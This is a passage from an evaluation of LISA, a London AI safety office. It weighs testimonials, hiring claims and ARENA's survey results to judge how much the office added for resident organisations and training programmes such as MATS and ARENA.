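- conditioning predictive models, or getting useful work safely out of systems that only make predictions
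- developmental interpretability, which studies how a network's internal structure forms during training
- natural abstractions, the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts
- causal foundations, which uses models of cause and effect to analyse an AI system's incentives.

None of these research agendas was new in September 2023. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had published a long paper on conditioning predictive models that February, for example, and John Wentworth had been writing about natural abstractions for years. LISA's residents may well have advanced them, but some residents could have done so in a MATS extension before LISA existed. Causal foundations was close to the subject of James Fox's doctorate, which Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind co-supervised, so researchers would probably have pursued it in London anyway.

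The claim about jobs is harder to check, because LISA gave no names, numbers or dates. Conmy and Callum McDougall, the lead author of *Copy Suppression*, are possible examples. Both had used LISA as their office during MATS, and by early 2026 ARENA listed both as members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Neel Nanda, who had supervised them in MATS, was on the same team. He called their paper "solid and genuinely valuable" and was glad LISA had hosted them. But Nanda already knew their work, which is a likelier explanation for their jobs than the office where they did some of it.

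People on the same career path were also finding such jobs before LISA opened. O'Rourke and McDougall reported that recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic asked about promising participants after the ARENA course of May and June 2023. OpenAI hired one participant for its team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, and another reached the final rounds for an engineering job at Google DeepMind. LISA may have helped its residents by giving them somewhere to work until they found jobs, but its list of employers does not show how many would have been hired without it.

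### What the testimonials describe

LISA also offered donors testimonials from the five groups in its first office. Four of the five writers sat on its advisory board, and several said they hoped to stay, so they had good reason to help LISA raise money. Their general praise is therefore weak evidence, but they also described specific benefits that are easier to assess.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wrote in LISA's collection that conversations over lunch and dinner and the many talented people in the office had led to "multiple research collaborations", though he did not name any. Henry Sleight of MATS reported that several scholars had started projects with LISA members they had not, to his knowledge, worked closely with before, and that one had accepted a job at a member organisation.

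Leap Labs also made a hire through a shared office, though the office may not have been LISA's. Jessica Rumbelow, its chief executive, wrote that its first full-time research employee was an ARENA graduate whom she had "first met in the office". This is good evidence that sharing an office can lead to a hire. But in his testimonial, written before ARENA's third course began in January 2024, McDougall already named Leap Labs among the employers of people from the second course, which took place at Moorgate. If Rumbelow's employee was one of those participants, the two could have met there, months before LISA opened.

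BlueDot Impact needed extra facilitators at the last minute for workshops it was running with the British government, and found them at LISA. It might have found facilitators anyway among its many course graduates, but having qualified people in the same building must have been useful. BlueDot was also working with a civil servant who regularly used the office and liked being able to talk to researchers there.

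Apollo, Leap Labs and BlueDot all said that LISA had taken administrative work off them. Hobbhahn mentioned food and office equipment. This is plausible, but it is the benefit least specific to LISA, since an ordinary serviced office would have done some of the same work. Such an office could not easily have offered introductions. Rumbelow wrote that members could often personally refer one another to people in government and at other labs.

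### Whether the MATS extension needed LISA

Sleight made the strongest claim, that MATS 4.1, the autumn 2023 extension, "would not have been possible without LISA". He was in a good position to know, as the only MATS team member left in London, but he also advised LISA, which MATS's directors had co-founded.

The claim is hard to accept literally. SERI MATS had already run an extension at Moorgate and, before LISA's company existed, was planning another in London for the autumn. Nine of that autumn's 25 scholars did not go to LISA.

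Sleight was right in a narrower sense. By September MATS had handed most of its London operation to LISA, and if LISA had suddenly closed, 16 scholars would have had nowhere to work. But MATS's own directors had chosen to rely on LISA. If they had never founded it, they would most likely have kept a MATS office in London, with the same staff and perhaps the same funder. The scholars would still have had desks, and probably some neighbours from other organisations, as they had at Moorgate. LISA's main contribution was probably an office that stayed open between cohorts and had its own staff to look after everyone in it.

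The two organisations remained closely connected, which makes their effects harder to separate. According to MATS, its London team started a weekly series of short talks during the next extension, in spring 2024, and then handed it over to LISA. LISA also held Thursday talks by Apollo, BlueDot and visitors. A scholar who met a collaborator at one of these events could reasonably have credited either organisation.

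MATS surveyed 16 scholars at the end of that extension, and surveyed and interviewed 18 about five months later. The delay was sensible because MATS had said, when discussing its summer 2023 programme, that a scholar's research and career were difficult to judge until three to twelve months afterwards. Some scholars in spring 2024 worked from FAR Labs in Berkeley, so MATS could in principle compare LISA with a similar office. The comparison would be imperfect, because scholars who went to London and scholars who stayed in Berkeley may have differed in their mentors, projects and job prospects.

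### What ARENA's participants thought

ARENA has since collected the most regular evidence about the office. At the end of each course, it asked participants how valuable being at LISA had been and, separately, how much they had enjoyed the course.

| Course | Participants | Value of being at LISA | Enjoyment of the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2024 | 33 | 8.9/10 | 9.1/10 |
| April–May 2025 | 28 | 9.6/10 | 9.3/10 |
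| September–October 2025 | 27 | 9.7/10 | 8.9/10 |
| January–February 2026 | 29 | 9.9/10 | 9.7/10 |

In the latest survey, 26 people gave LISA full marks and the other three gave it nine out of ten. Participants seem to have rated LISA separately from the course, because in autumn 2025 their enjoyment of the course fell while ARENA recorded a slightly higher mark for LISA.

These are still opinions, given on the last day by people who had not taken the course anywhere else. ARENA was also not independent of LISA. Fox directed ARENA during the 2024 course and reviewed the report on the course while also co-leading LISA.

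The comments are more useful than the marks. One participant in 2024 told ARENA they had met people from Apollo and BlueDot whom they couldn't have reached otherwise. Another learned from a LASR Labs team working on something very similar. Both benefits came from the other people at LISA. But many participants praised their classmates and teachers, whom they would have met at any venue where ARENA taught in person.

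There is much less evidence that LISA led to jobs. Eight participants in the spring 2025 course had offers of full-time safety work or doctoral places by the end, but ARENA noted that most of them already had these offers when they arrived. Four people on the 2026 course were being considered for jobs when it finished, and one of them said this was a direct result of doing ARENA at LISA. Only one person out of 29 said this, and even then it is unclear how much was due to the course and how much to the office.

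### Who stayed and who arrived

LISA's mix of users changed considerably in its first year and a half. Its early 2025 advertisement for a chief executive listed three times as many programmes as its original application.

| | First months | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations named | Apollo Research, Leap Labs, BlueDot Impact | Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact |
| Programmes named | MATS extension, ARENA | MATS extension, ARENA, LASR Labs, Pivotal Research, PIBBSS Fellowship, Catalyze Impact |
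| Affiliations of individual researchers | Ten named, "amongst others" | More than 50 |

Leap Labs is the only one of the original five groups missing from the advert. It may still have been a resident, because LISA was only giving examples. LISA still named Leap Labs alongside newer arrivals such as Pivotal in an undated strategy document, so the company probably stayed well beyond the first months. It has since described itself as a venture-funded business that uses interpretability "for knowledge discovery", according to MATS's *Jessica Rumbelow*. If it did leave, that change of direction may have been part of the reason.

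ARENA was still at LISA in early 2026, but it is less clear whether Apollo and BlueDot have kept their desks since early 2025. Hobbhahn spoke at the ARENA courses in 2025 and 2026, but he could have done so as a visitor.

The founders had hoped to help small organisations grow, but most of the growth LISA reported was in training programmes. These brought in more people who would soon need jobs, and LISA did not say how many found them. LISA had promised to evaluate its residents' impact routinely, and it made "impact analyses" part of the new chief executive's job, but no impact report from LISA or evaluation by a funder appears to be public. Open Philanthropy did increase its grants, which suggests that it was satisfied.

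ARENA's decisions are perhaps the best evidence that the office was worth having. It had already run a course in a commercial building and could have done so again, but it held its next five at LISA. The choice was not completely free, because ARENA's founder had advised LISA and the two organisations shared a main funder. Still, ARENA was responsible for making its courses work, and it kept returning after Fox had stepped down as its director.

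The larger office probably also helped ARENA to expand. Nearly 400 people applied for its third course, in early 2024, which had only 11 participants. The next one, in September, had 33, and ARENA listed LISA's bigger office among the main changes. By then LISA held some 80 to 100 people from other programmes, universities and AI safety organisations. ARENA also had a new team by that time, but tripling the course's size would have been difficult without more space.
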